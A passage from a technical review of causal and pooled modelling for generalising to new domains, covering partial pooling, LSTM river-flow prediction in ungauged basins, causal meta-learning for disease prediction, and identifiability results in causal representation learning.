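| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects in photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
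| Tumour slides, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wildlife at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over all images and −0.60 in the selected subset. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most commonly misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the algorithm was not simply picking hard cases. The selected wildlife pictures include partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the excluded ones look more like the training data, with animals centred in the frame in daylight. Among the X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs).

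Better models may do worse on far fewer X-rays than the 77% in the subset, because images on which all the models agree do not affect the ranking. For example, if better models do worse on 100 images and every model is right about another 900, the correlation over all 1,000 is still negative. Differences in labelling could also contribute to the negative correlation. If radiologists in the new hospital system apply a label differently, a model that has learned the old definition well will make more apparent mistakes there.

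Still, the result makes good average performance weaker evidence that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts. A hospital that chose the model with the best overall accuracy could be choosing a worse one for some of its patients. The study doesn't test whether a model restricted to causes would serve those patients better, because the models it compares differ in architecture, pretraining and settings, not in whether their inputs are causal.

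### Good predictions and correct effects

All of these studies measure how well models predict, and none tests whether an action has the same effect in a new place, although people often conflate the two. High blood pressure helps predict diabetes in a new population because diabetes tends to raise blood pressure. But lowering a patient's blood pressure would not cure the diabetes, so the same feature is misleading for choosing a treatment.

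The simulation with x and r shows that a model can forecast y very poorly in a new domain and still correctly predict the effect of changing x. When the relation with r reverses, the model that uses both features has an error of 5, compared with 1 in training. Its coefficient for x is still a, which is correct in both domains, so it correctly predicts the effect of raising x by one unit if changing x leaves r unchanged. Conversely, at the second of the two sites with a hidden confounder, a slope of 0.5 gave better forecasts than the true effect of 2.

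Nastl and Hardt's result is therefore not evidence that causal effects fail to transfer. They separately give an example of an effect that did vary, in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. They add that social scientists expect such variation and see no reason to think causal relations are universal. An effect can depend on local conditions that are missing from the data. For example, if a state has to hire thousands of new teachers at once to shrink its classes, their inexperience may cancel some of the benefit. A model could accurately predict Californian pupils' results from their earlier results and still overestimate the effect of smaller classes. Finding out whether the effect differs between the two states requires an experiment, or a convincing substitute for one, in both.

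## Pooling data from many individuals

Methods that look for invariant predictors discard whatever differs between individuals. A modeller can instead keep these differences by training one model on many individuals, with an input that indicates the kind of individual. Reddy and colleagues suggest a simple version of this, which adds each environment's averages to the inputs.

### Partial pooling

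Suppose a doctor wants to know how strongly one patient, j, responds to a drug. The average of the patient's own records is noisy if there are only a few of them. The average over all patients is more stable but ignores anything unusual about this one. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate for j = w × (j's own average) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = t / (t + s/n)

Here n is the number of records from j, t is the variance between individuals' true values, and s is the variance of the records within one individual. The patient's own average has an expected squared error of s/n, and the group average has one of t. The error of the mixture is

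w² s/n + (1 − w)² t

and the formula for w makes this as small as possible. With t = 1 and s = 4, the errors are:

| Records from j | Weight w | Error of own average | Error of group average | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A single record is much less accurate than the group average, but giving it a fifth of the weight still improves the estimate. With a hundred records, the group average hardly matters. In Li and colleagues' contrast between patients and watersheds, a patient with one recorded recovery belongs in the top row. A river with decades of daily readings belongs in the bottom row, even though readings from neighbouring days are too similar to count as independent records.

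A river with no gauge has n = 0, so w = 0 and the estimate is the group average. A modeller can improve on this by replacing the group average with a prediction from known characteristics, such as slope and soil. Then t is only the variance those characteristics leave unexplained. If they account for 90% of the variance between rivers, the error for an ungauged river falls from 1 to 0.1.

Partial pooling works well on average over a population but can mislead about particular members. Consider the schoolchildren who responded in opposite ways to feeling in control, and suppose the effect is +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. The group average is 0, which is wrong for every child. The variance between children is 1, so with one record and s = 4, the estimate for a child whose effect is +1 will average only 0.2. A characteristic that predicts which group a child belongs to would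 fix this, but data from more children would not.

### One network for 531 rivers

Hydrology provides the fullest test of pooling, because thousands of rivers have long records and most of the world's watersheds have no gauge at all. The usual model is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent neural network with memory cells that can carry information, such as how much snow has built up, over many months. Hydrologists score predictions by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

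NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the river's average flow scores 0. There is no lower limit.

Kratzert (2019), in *Learning universal hydrological behaviors via machine learning*, trained each network on data from 531 basins (watersheds) in the United States. To predict each day's flow, the networks used 270 days of data on rain, temperature, sunlight and humidity. Some also received 27 fixed descriptors of each basin's climate, vegetation, soil and terrain. The test used the same basins in different years, and the figures are for the average prediction of eight networks.

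| | Median NSE | Mean NSE | Basins at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 0.64 | 0.49 | 20 |
| Weather and descriptors | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2 |

The network needs descriptors to predict different responses to the same weather, such as a sharp flood in a steep basin with thin soil and a slow rise in a flat, sandy one. The mean rose more than the median because the descriptors helped most in the basins with the worst predictions.

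It is harder to predict a basin that supplied no training data. In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) split the 531 basins into groups and predicted each group with networks trained on the others. The median NSE was 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a standard hydrological model calibrated separately on 15 years of each basin's own data, and 0.58 for the US government's National Water Model. In a typical basin, the networks predicted better from other rivers' data and a description of the basin than the standard model did from the basin's own record.

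This is consistent with Li and colleagues' report that a model from one watershed does poorly on another. Slope and soil are constant within a single basin, so a model can learn how flow depends on them from the records of hundreds of basins but not from the records of one.

### Why a single basin is not enough

In traditional hydrology, a model fitted to one river usually predicts that river better than a model fitted to many. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, show that the reverse holds for LSTMs. They tuned and trained separate networks for each of 531 river basins and compared them with networks trained on all the basins at once. The pooled networks did better overall, even though each separate network only had to predict the river it was trained on. Pooling was not yet common, as 122 of the 150 papers from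 2021 to 2023 that the team surveyed used networks trained on individual basins.

Part of the explanation is a ceiling on what the network can predict. The last step of the usual design is a weighted sum of numbers that always lie between −1 and 1, plus a constant b:

highest possible prediction = b + Σᵢ |Wᵢ|

For example, with a constant of 1 and two weights of 3 and 2, no storm could produce a prediction above 6. Training fits the weights to the flows in the data, so a network trained on one quiet river has a low ceiling. In the test years, more than 6,000 daily flows exceeded the ceiling of the network for their own basin, while only 10 exceeded that of the pooled network.

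Accuracy was still rising when the training set reached all 531 basins. Kratzert and colleagues also trained networks on groups of similar basins. These did better than networks trained on random groups of the same size, but worse on average than the network trained on all the basins. Other networks outperformed the pooled network in some basins, and the team found no reliable way to predict which ones.

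Pooling data from a small number of river basins can work poorly. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) held out 17 basins and trained on between 3 and 70 others. Even with 70, an LSTM did worse than a method that combines several hydrological models and predicts their weights from each basin's characteristics. With 20 or 30 training basins, the LSTM sometimes did worse than with 3.

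### Ungauged rivers since 2024

Google's public flood forecasts, which cover more than 80 countries, rely on an LSTM trained on rivers around the world. Its developers tested it on 5,680 gauges, predicting each one with a network trained without data from that gauge or from the test years. They compared it with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system, on floods of a size expected every one, two or five years. The network's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day, even though GloFAS had been calibrated on some of the test gauges.

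Reliability was still modest. On a scale where 1 means no missed floods and no false alarms, the network's average score for five-year floods ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the southwest Pacific.

The most informative recent comparison is between an LSTM and a physical model that also learns from pooled data. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) built CaRT+, which moves water between stores and always conserves the total. A neural network predicts the model's 35 parameters for each basin from the basin's descriptors. On gauged rivers in Britain, the United States and Australia, its median NSE was within 0.02 of an LSTM's. The next table gives the median NSE for basins left out of training.

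| | Britain (64 basins) | United States (68) | Australia (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.692 |
| CaRT+ | 0.755 | 0.674 | 0.614 |
| CaRT+, averaged over altered descriptors | 0.765 | 0.704 | 0.708 |

For the last row, Xia added random noise to each basin's descriptors, ran the model 32 times and averaged the flows. This helps because the descriptors often fit several very different rivers, and an average over plausible rivers is safer than a single guess. The averaging serves the same purpose as giving weight to the group average in partial pooling. Where the model already had a basin's own record, this amount of noise worsened its predictions, lowering the median in Britain from 0.863 to 0.830.

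Both models performed poorly in dry basins. Across the 22 driest American basins left out of training, the LSTM's median was 0.345 and CaRT+'s was 0.256, compared with 0.768 and 0.743 in the other 46. In some basins, the descriptors lacked information needed to predict the flow. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, water drains through porous rock into an aquifer and never reaches the gauge. CaRT+ predicted 2.7 times the actual volume, and the LSTM predicted 1.5 times. Averaging over altered descriptors did not correct the predictions in most such basins, because adding noise to the descriptors cannot supply the missing information about the rock.

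Better descriptors are therefore an obvious target. *Basin2Vec* (Talha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to summarise maps of a basin's weather, terrain and soil as a list of numbers, without using any flow records. Overlapping basins get similar lists, as does the same basin in different years. The paper reports a median NSE on unseen basins 3.5 times that of the strongest alternatives, but a ratio of NSE scores is a poor guide to the size of the errors. Because NSE cannot exceed 1, the alternatives must have scored under 0.29, far below the 0.69 that an LSTM with ordinary descriptors reached in 2019.

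Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) split 480 gauges from a global archive into two halves and predicted each half with a model trained on the other. The median R² was 0.545 but the mean was only 0.202, so the model must have failed badly at a minority of gauges. *AIFL* (2026), a global forecasting model, had a median NSE of 0.53 on 2,003 basins, even though it was predicting new years at gauged locations. For forecasts more than five days ahead, its median NSE fell below zero as the weather forecasts it relied on got worse.

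### CauSTream

The networks above learn to predict flow without producing a causal graph. Wan, Shah and colleagues (2025) introduced *CauSTream* as a form of causal representation learning. It learns two causal graphs. One connects weather variables at a station to each other and to local runoff. The other connects stations along the river, so that flow upstream can influence flow downstream on the same day or the next.

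The data do not include runoff, so the model represents it with two learned numbers per station per day. Training rewards accurate forecasts and penalises graphs that have many arrows or contain loops. The "shared" version computes runoff from weather in the same way for all stations. In the "local" version, a second network generates separate parameters for each station.

Wan and colleagues tested it on four years of data from 73 stations on the Brazos, 10 on the Colorado in Texas and 8 on the upper Mississippi. The strongest baseline was CSF, an earlier causal method. The table gives NSE for forecasts one day and seven days ahead.

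| River basin | CSF, 1 day | CauSTream (local), 1 day | CSF, 7 days | CauSTream (local), 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazos | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Colorado | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Upper Mississippi | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The graph penalties seem to matter, since removing them lowered the one-day score on the Brazos from 0.89 to 0.79. The learned runoff also closely matched runoff from a calibrated physical model. But the claim that CauSTream's advantage grows with longer forecasts holds against CSF only on the Colorado. On the upper Mississippi, its lead over CSF shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02.

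The graph of stations mostly follows the direction of the river, though it misses some long-distance links. Water can take four to nine days to travel between two of the Brazos stations, but the model allows delays of only one day. It is also unclear how much of the agreement with the river's direction the model learned from the data. The method includes a filter that rules out connections inconsistent with the river network, but according to the description of the experiments, no model received prior knowledge.

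Wan and colleagues report no test on an unseen basin, or on an unseen station in a familiar basin. Their results from three basins show that the method can be trained in different climates, but not that a trained model transfers to a new one. As described, CauSTream could not forecast an ungauged river, because it needs recent flow as an input. They also do not compare it with LSTMs trained on hundreds of basins, so the results do not show whether learning a graph adds anything to pooling.

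### Pooling by similarity of mechanism

Pooling can make predictions worse if the individuals are too different, a problem called negative transfer. *Bayesian Meta-Learning for Improving Generalizability of Health Prediction Models* (Wharrie, Eick and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by pooling mainly between cases with similar causes. Meta-learning means training on many tasks so that a model can adapt to a new one with little data. In this paper each task is a disease, but the same mathematics would allow each patient to be a task.

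They start by applying partial pooling to neural networks. Global parameters serve as the group average, and each disease's own parameters depart from them as far as the disease's data justify. They then add a level of parameters between these two, shared by related diseases. To decide which diseases are related, they compare estimates of what causes each one. One measure uses invariant causal prediction. Another uses Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited genetic variants as natural experiments. For instance, if a variant raises blood pressure and affects stroke in no other way, its association with stroke reveals the effect of blood pressure. A third measure compares causal graphs learned from the data, and a non-causal one compares how strongly each input is associated with each disease.

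The researchers trained the models on data from 223,756 people in the UK Biobank to predict 25 diseases from age, sex, past diagnoses and medication. They then adapted the models to predict stroke in FinnGen, a Finnish dataset of 472,845 people. The table gives the AUC for some of the tasks.

| Task | Separate models | Equal pooling | Non-causal similarity | Mendelian randomisation | Invariant prediction |
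|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic stroke (blocked artery) | 0.694 | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.728 |
| Subdural or epidural bleed | 0.720 | 0.707 | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.736 |
| Subarachnoid bleed | 0.601 | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.616 | 0.576 |
| Any stroke, in FinnGen | – | 0.738 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.767 |

Equal pooling improved predictions for four of the six types of stroke in the UK data but made them worse for the two types of bleed in the table. Subarachnoid bleeds were more common in women, while most of the other strokes were more common in men. But the equally pooled model predicted subarachnoid bleeds more confidently for men. Pooling by Mendelian randomisation reversed this, making the predictions more confident for women.

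In the Finnish data, choosing related diseases by a non-causal measure raised the AUC by 0.012, and the best causal measure added another 0.017. Causal similarity therefore had a modest but real advantage in a new population, though not on every task. In the UK, the non-causal measure did very slightly better for two types of stroke. The causal measures also depend on assumptions that researchers cannot confirm from health records. Invariant prediction, for example, assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

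### Different graphs with shared dynamics

Standard causal discovery starts again with every new individual, even if the same physics applies to all of them. Amortised causal discovery, which Löwe, Madras, Zemel and Welling proposed in 2020, trains one model on many individuals whose graphs differ. It has two parts:

graph of individual j = encoder(j's time series)

j's next state = decoder(j's current state, graph of j) + noise

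The encoder is a neural network that takes an individual's record as input and estimates a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which. The decoder predicts what happens next, given that graph. Training adjusts both parts until the predictions are accurate. All individuals share the decoder, so it learns what an arrow does from all their data. The method is called "amortised" because the work of learning is spread over the whole group. Once trained, the encoder can estimate a graph for a new individual without further training.

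Balls connected by springs are a typical test case. Each simulation connects different pairs of balls, but a spring always pulls in the same way. A model that has learned how springs behave needs only a short record of a new set of balls to work out which ones are connected. Similarly, valleys with different networks of streams might share one rule for how water moves downstream.

The method requires a record of the new individual, so it can be used for individualisation but cannot infer the graph of a river without a gauge. It also assumes that an arrow means the same thing in everyone. For the schoolchildren, the model would need two types of arrow, one where feeling in control raises effort and one where it lowers effort. Because the method chooses arrows by how much they improve prediction, hidden variables can mislead it, as they can a Granger causality test. Löwe and co-authors extended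 the method to handle some hidden confounding, but the extension still relies on the shared dynamics.

### Interventions that nobody in the data has undergone

A pooled model can predict an ungauged river accurately and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody changed that river's basin. Suppose the share of rain that reaches a river is

0.6 − 0.1F − 0.3D

where F is the fraction of the basin under forest and D is the fraction with deep soil. Nobody has mapped the soil, but forests grow where it is deep, so D equals F in every basin. A model trained on enough basins will learn

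0.6 − 0.4F

For a new basin that is half forest, the model correctly predicts 0.4. If a company fells all the trees, the model predicts a rise to 0.6, but the soil is still there, so the true share is 0.45. The model overstates the effect of felling fourfold, and tests on unseen basins would not reveal the error as long as forest and deep soil occur together. Adding more such basins would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong coefficient.

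The same applies to pooling hospitals. In the earlier example of a hidden confounder, if nine in ten hospitals resembled site A (slope 3.5) and the rest resembled site B (slope 0.5), the average slope would be 3.2, although the drug's true effect is 2 everywhere.

Some interventions are missing from the data. The American river dataset is limited to basins with little human influence, so it contains few examples of what dams or heavy pumping do. A physical model such as CaRT+ will still conserve water when its inputs are changed, but a network sets its parameters from the descriptors, and that network learned from comparisons between basins. CauSTream's graphs could in principle help answer questions about the effects of interventions, but CauSTream leaves "what-if" analysis to future work and assumes that there are no hidden variables like soil depth in the example.

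Pooling can support conclusions about an intervention when some individuals received it for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as in randomised trials at different hospitals. The partial pooling formula then applies to the measured effects. For a hospital with no trial of its own, the best estimate is the average effect at the others, adjusted for any recorded characteristics that change the effect, and t measures how far that hospital's true effect is likely to be from this estimate.

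## Recovering causal variables from raw data

The pooled river model failed because nobody had mapped soil depth, so it couldn't separate the effect of forest from that of deep soil. But soil depth may affect recorded data, such as satellite images that show how quickly the ground dries. Causal representation learning tries to recover variables like soil depth from such data. Most of its theory concerns identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would be enough to recover them.

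Let z₁, …, z_d be the latent causal variables and f the mixing function that turns them into the measurements x:

x = f(z)

Both f and the causal graph that connects the latent variables are unknown.

Most results share four assumptions:

- f is smooth and invertible, so two different states of the system never produce the same measurements.
- f is the same in every environment.
- The latent variables have independent noise terms, so no hidden confounder links them.
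- The analyst knows how many latent variables there are, or can work it out from the data.

These assumptions are demanding if the environments are patients or watersheds. Invertibility means that everything in the causal model must leave a trace in the measurements. At Castle Creek, where water drains away through porous rock, satellite images could not reveal the rock unless it changed something visible from above. A shared mixing function means that the same underlying state produces the same measurements in every environment. This assumption fails for two hospitals with different scanners, and for two valleys with different tree cover if wet soil looks different under trees than on bare ground. An analyst could treat scanner type or tree cover as another latent variable, but would then have more variables to recover.

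### Why one dataset is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the simpler problem of recovering latent variables that do not influence one another. One dataset is enough if f is linear and the latent variables are not normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that one dataset is no longer enough if f can be nonlinear. Locatello and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about disentanglement, or learning a separate coordinate for each factor behind the data. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues treat both results as well known in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024).

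A short construction shows why. Take two independent latent variables and rescale each one so that it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables are also independent and have the same distribution as the old ones. Since f is unknown, a model can include a step that turns u₁ and u₂ back into z₁ and z₂ before it produces the measurements. This model fits the data exactly as well as the correct one, so neither more data nor a larger network would help distinguish them. If z₁ is soil depth and z₂ is rainfall, u₁ is a blend of the two with no physical meaning.

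Causal relations add another ambiguity. Suppose runoff := soil water + noise, where the noise is independent of soil water. Soil water and noise carry the same information as soil water and runoff, but the graph of soil water and noise has no arrow because the two are independent. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) call this the "spurious ICA solution" in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*.

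Some ambiguity remains even in the best case. Researchers usually count the variables as recovered if they are correct up to permutation and rescaling. Permutation means the algorithm lists the variables in an arbitrary order and without names. Rescaling means it may replace each variable with a smooth invertible function of that variable alone, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, or the logarithm of a dose. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data cannot remove these ambiguities.

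A recovered model cannot predict the result of an intervention in degrees or milligrams until somebody matches its variables to known quantities. It can still show how strong each causal arrow is. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure this strength by how much the joint distribution would change if the effect responded to an independent copy of the cause instead of the cause itself. The measure does not depend on the variables' units.

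### A second environment

An example with a linear mixing function shows how a second environment helps. Suppose two independent latent variables are normally distributed with variance 1, and

x₁ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂

x₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

The measurements x₁ and x₂ are then uncorrelated and have variance 1. Any other rotation of z₁ and z₂ would give the same result, so the data do not determine which rotation is correct. Now suppose z₁ has variance 4 in a second environment.

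| | Variance of x₁ | Variance of x₂ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ has variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z₁ has variance 4 | 2.92 | 2.08 | 1.44 |
| Difference | 1.92 | 1.08 | 1.44 |

The differences are 3 × 0.8², 3 × 0.6² and 3 × 0.8 × 0.6, so all the extra variation lies along (0.8, 0.6), the direction in which z₁ moves the measurements. The direction for z₂ must be perpendicular to it, because otherwise the measurements would be correlated in the original environment. The two covariance matrices therefore determine both directions, apart from their signs.

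If both variances had risen to 4, every entry would be four times as large and the comparison would not help identify the latent variables, so the variances have to change by different ratios. With three latent variables, ratios of 4, 1 and 1 would determine the direction of z₁ but leave the other two free to rotate, while ratios of 4, 2 and 1 would determine all three directions.

### When one latent variable causes another

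Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, show that this comparison can give the wrong answer if the latent variables influence each other. In their example, z₂ influences z₁:

z₁ := −z₂ + ε

x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂

x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂

Here z₂ and the noise term ε are independent and have variance 1, and a second environment reduces the variance of z₂ to ¼. Substituting the formula for z₁ gives

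x₁ = −2ε + 4z₂

x₂ = 2ε − 3z₂

A model with two independent latent variables, ε and z₂, therefore fits both environments perfectly. Comparing the covariance matrices would recover ε instead of z₁ and miss the arrow between z₁ and z₂.

A perfect intervention on z₁ resolves this. It cuts all the arrows into z₁ but lets z₁ keep varying. Suppose a third environment gives z₁ a variance of 1 and makes it independent of z₂.

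| Environment | Variance of x₁ | Covariance | Variance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 | −16 | 13 |
| z₂ has variance ¼ | 8 | −7 | 6.25 |
| Perfect intervention on z₁ | 8 | −6 | 5 |

An analyst can now recover everything in three steps:

1. Invert the covariance matrices for the first two environments and subtract one from the other. Every entry of the result is 3, which corresponds to 3(x₁ + x₂)². For normal distributions, the inverse covariance matrix determines how the log density varies, and the mechanisms that stayed the same cancel. Only z₂ is left, so z₂ = x₁ + x₂, up to scale.
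2. In the third environment, z₁ is uncorrelated with z₂. The only combination of the measurements that is uncorrelated with x₁ + x₂ there is ½x₁ + x₂, up to scale, so this is z₁.
3. Regress z₁ on z₂ in the environment with no intervention. The slope is −1, which is the missing arrow.

Squires and colleagues prove that this works for any number of latent variables if f and all the mechanisms are linear. The result requires one dataset without an intervention and one perfect intervention on each latent variable, but it doesn't require knowing which variable each environment targets. With fewer single-variable interventions, some pairs of models are impossible to tell apart.

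If all the interventions are soft, meaning that they leave the causal arrows in place, the data show which variables affect which others, but not which of those effects are direct. For example, an analyst would learn that weather affects soil water and that both affect runoff, but not whether weather also affects runoff by a route that bypasses the soil.

Other work extends the linear case. In *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024) allow more latent variables than measurements, using statistics beyond the covariance. They again need one perfect intervention per latent variable. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) covers interventions that hold several variables constant at once. Its method looks for the representation in which the interventions leave the sparsest trace.

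Most natural differences between patients are soft interventions at best. For example, a patient with a slow metabolism responds less to a statin by day 30, but the statin still affects their LDL. Randomising a drug is a perfect intervention on treatment, but treatment is seldom the variable that needs recovering, and nobody can randomly assign severity of illness. In a river basin, a dam that releases water on a fixed schedule comes close to a perfect intervention on streamflow, but no equivalent exists for the soil water of a whole valley.

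### Nonlinear mixing functions

von Kügelgen and colleagues allow f and the mechanisms to be nonlinear and of unknown form. Their main theorem requires a pair of environments for each latent variable, with a different perfect intervention on that variable in each. The analyst has to know which environments form a pair, but not which variable they target.

The proof uses the same kind of cancellation as in the linear example. Let p and p′ be the densities of the measurements in the two environments, and let q and q′ be the distributions that the interventions give to zᵢ. Everything else is the same in both environments, including f, so

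p′(x) / p(x) = q′(zᵢ) / q(zᵢ)

The ratio q′(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ) depends only on zᵢ. If q and q′ are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, the ratio is exp(zᵢ − ½), and its logarithm is zᵢ minus a constant. In principle, a classifier trained to predict which of the two environments a measurement came from could be used to estimate this ratio. To identify zᵢ from the ratio, the ratio must either always increase or always decrease with zᵢ, since otherwise two values of zᵢ could give the same ratio.

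Comparing one intervention with ordinary data is harder because the denominator is then p(zᵢ | causes of zᵢ), so the ratio also depends on the causes. For two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable are still enough to recover the variables, unless the mechanisms happen to be finely tuned to one another. In both theorems, only the order and scale of the variables remain ambiguous. In simulations with two latent variables, the model with the correct graph and targets usually fitted new data best.

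Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, focus on learning the causal graph. They do not assume the number of hidden variables is known, and they need at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable.

Varıcı and co-authors use the score, which is the gradient of the log density. In a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, the log density is

log p(z₁) + log p(z₂ | z₁) + log p(z₃ | z₂)

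Changing the mechanism for z₃ changes only the derivatives with respect to z₃ and its cause z₂. If the mixing function is linear, the method can search for the representation in which each intervention changes the fewest derivatives.

A pair of perfect interventions is hard to find in medical data. Two wards with automatic insulin pumps set to different targets might come close for blood sugar, if the pumps worked well enough to override the effects of diet and illness. Hospitals have no such control over most other internal variables.

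### Several views

Pairs of measurements of the same system can also help recover latent variables, if some of those variables keep exactly the same values within each pair. *Causal Representation Learning* (Magliacane, 2026) presents a 2020 theorem by Locatello and co-authors for the case where the analyst knows how many latent variables stayed the same in each pair, but not which ones. The theorem requires that for every variable, two of the possible sets of unchanged variables have only that variable in common.

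With three variables, for example, some pairs might share z₁ and z₂, others z₁ and z₃, and others z₂ and z₃. Only z₁ is shared in both of the first two groups, and the other two combinations of groups isolate z₂ and z₃ in the same way. Training a network to reconstruct the pairs then recovers all three variables, up to permutation and rescaling.

If z₁ stays the same exactly when z₂ does, a method can separate them from z₃ but not from each other. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) describes such variables as block-identified. The learned block contains all the information about z₁ and z₂ and none about z₃, but each of its coordinates may mix z₁ and z₂.

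Two scans of one patient on the same morning fit this setting well, because the patient's anatomy stays the same while their position and the machine's settings change. Scans from before and after a treatment fit less well, because much else may change between them. For a watershed, a satellite image and a radar reading from the same hour could serve as two views of the soil water. Each view would have its own mixing function, which Yao and colleagues allow.

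### Time series

Methods for time series usually assume that an action changes how some latent variables evolve at each step, while the others follow their usual dynamics given the previous step. Yao and colleagues point out that this is neither a standard intervention nor a counterfactual, because the noise stays as it was but untargeted variables can still change through their usual dynamics.

Under these assumptions, several methods can separate the variables that an action targets from the rest if no latent variable influences another within the same time step. These methods cannot separate variables from one another if actions always target them together.

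Whether the restriction on effects within a time step holds depends on the interval between measurements. Insulin lowers blood sugar within hours, so daily readings would violate the restriction, while readings every few minutes might satisfy it. Daily data are also too coarse for a steep basin where rain reaches the river gauge the same day, but may suit a river fed slowly by groundwater.

### Whether the information has to be causal

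Yao and colleagues argue that many of these results depend less on causality than on invariance. In their account, a method has to keep enough information about the latent variables and make the representation consistent with some property that stays the same across datasets.

| Extra information | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Two views of one system | The exact values of some latent variables |
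| An intervention on one latent variable | The distribution of the variables it does not influence |
| A time series with actions | The distribution of some latent variables, given the previous step |
| Several prediction tasks | The latent variables that the tasks depend on |
| One prediction task in several domains | The error of the best predictor |

Yao and colleagues prove that these two conditions recover each invariant group of variables as a block. Their theorem applies only if letting any variable from outside the group into the representation would break the invariance, and if the analyst knows which datasets share which invariance. They show that 30 earlier identifiability results are special cases of the theorem. Latent variables outside every invariant group generally stay unidentified, but they can be recovered if they are independent of the rest and the representation keeps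 all the information in the measurements.

To test the argument, they simulated a change that makes no causal sense, which they call a "nintervention". In a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, they replaced z₂ with unrelated random values but kept z₃ dependent on the original ones, so the joint distribution of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same. They then trained an autoencoder with a penalty for any change in the distribution of two of its coordinates. Those coordinates predicted z₁ and z₃ with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, but z₂ with only 0.07. The method found the stable variables even though the change was not a causal intervention.

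This makes the variables easier to find than the earlier theorems suggest, but it does not show how they cause one another. Even if a method recovered altitude and temperature perfectly from two views of a landscape, the joint distribution of altitude and temperature in one country may fit a causal arrow in either direction. Knowing that the two views share both variables does not help determine which direction is correct.

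Differences between environments can reveal which of two variables causes the other. Reizinger and colleagues treat each environment as a random draw, much as partial pooling treats each patient's drug response as a draw from a population. One parameter governs the distribution of the cause, and an independent one governs the mechanism that produces the effect. They prove that for two measured variables, the causal direction is identifiable if either parameter varies between environments. For example, the distribution of altitude differs between Austria and Switzerland, but altitude affects temperature the same way in both. With data from many such countries, this variation is enough in principle to identify altitude as the cause.

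The framework also assumes that the order of observations within an environment does not matter. This is reasonable for different patients at one hospital, but not for repeated visits by a patient who is getting worse or for daily flow in a river.

### General environments

Two hospitals or two valleys rarely differ by a single clean intervention. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) require a more realistic theory to allow soft interventions, let several mechanisms change at once, and work even if the analyst doesn't know which mechanisms changed or which environments share a change.

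Their main theorem allows a nonlinear mixing function of unknown form. Each latent variable has the form

zᵢ := fᵢ(causes of zᵢ) + normally distributed noise

and both fᵢ and the noise may differ between environments. A second theorem also lets the size of the noise depend on the causes.

The theorem relies on the variables that have no effects of their own, such as streamflow in the shortened watershed model. Such a variable appears in only one term of the log density,

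−(zᵢ − fᵢ(causes of zᵢ))² / (2σᵢ²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of the noise. Differentiating this twice with respect to zᵢ gives −1/σᵢ², which does not depend on any of the latent variables. If zᵢ did have an effect, it would also appear inside that effect's function, and the second derivative would generally vary. This difference lets the algorithm find a variable without effects. The causes of that variable are the ones that remain related to it after accounting for all the others. The algorithm then records these arrows, sets the variable aside, and repeats the process with the rest.

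The algorithm cannot calculate these derivatives directly because it does not have the latent variables. It has to find a representation that fits the data from every environment and has as few links as possible. If the environments differ in enough independent ways, only representations with the correct pattern of derivatives will do so. The theorem needs at least

3n + 3m + t − 2s + 1

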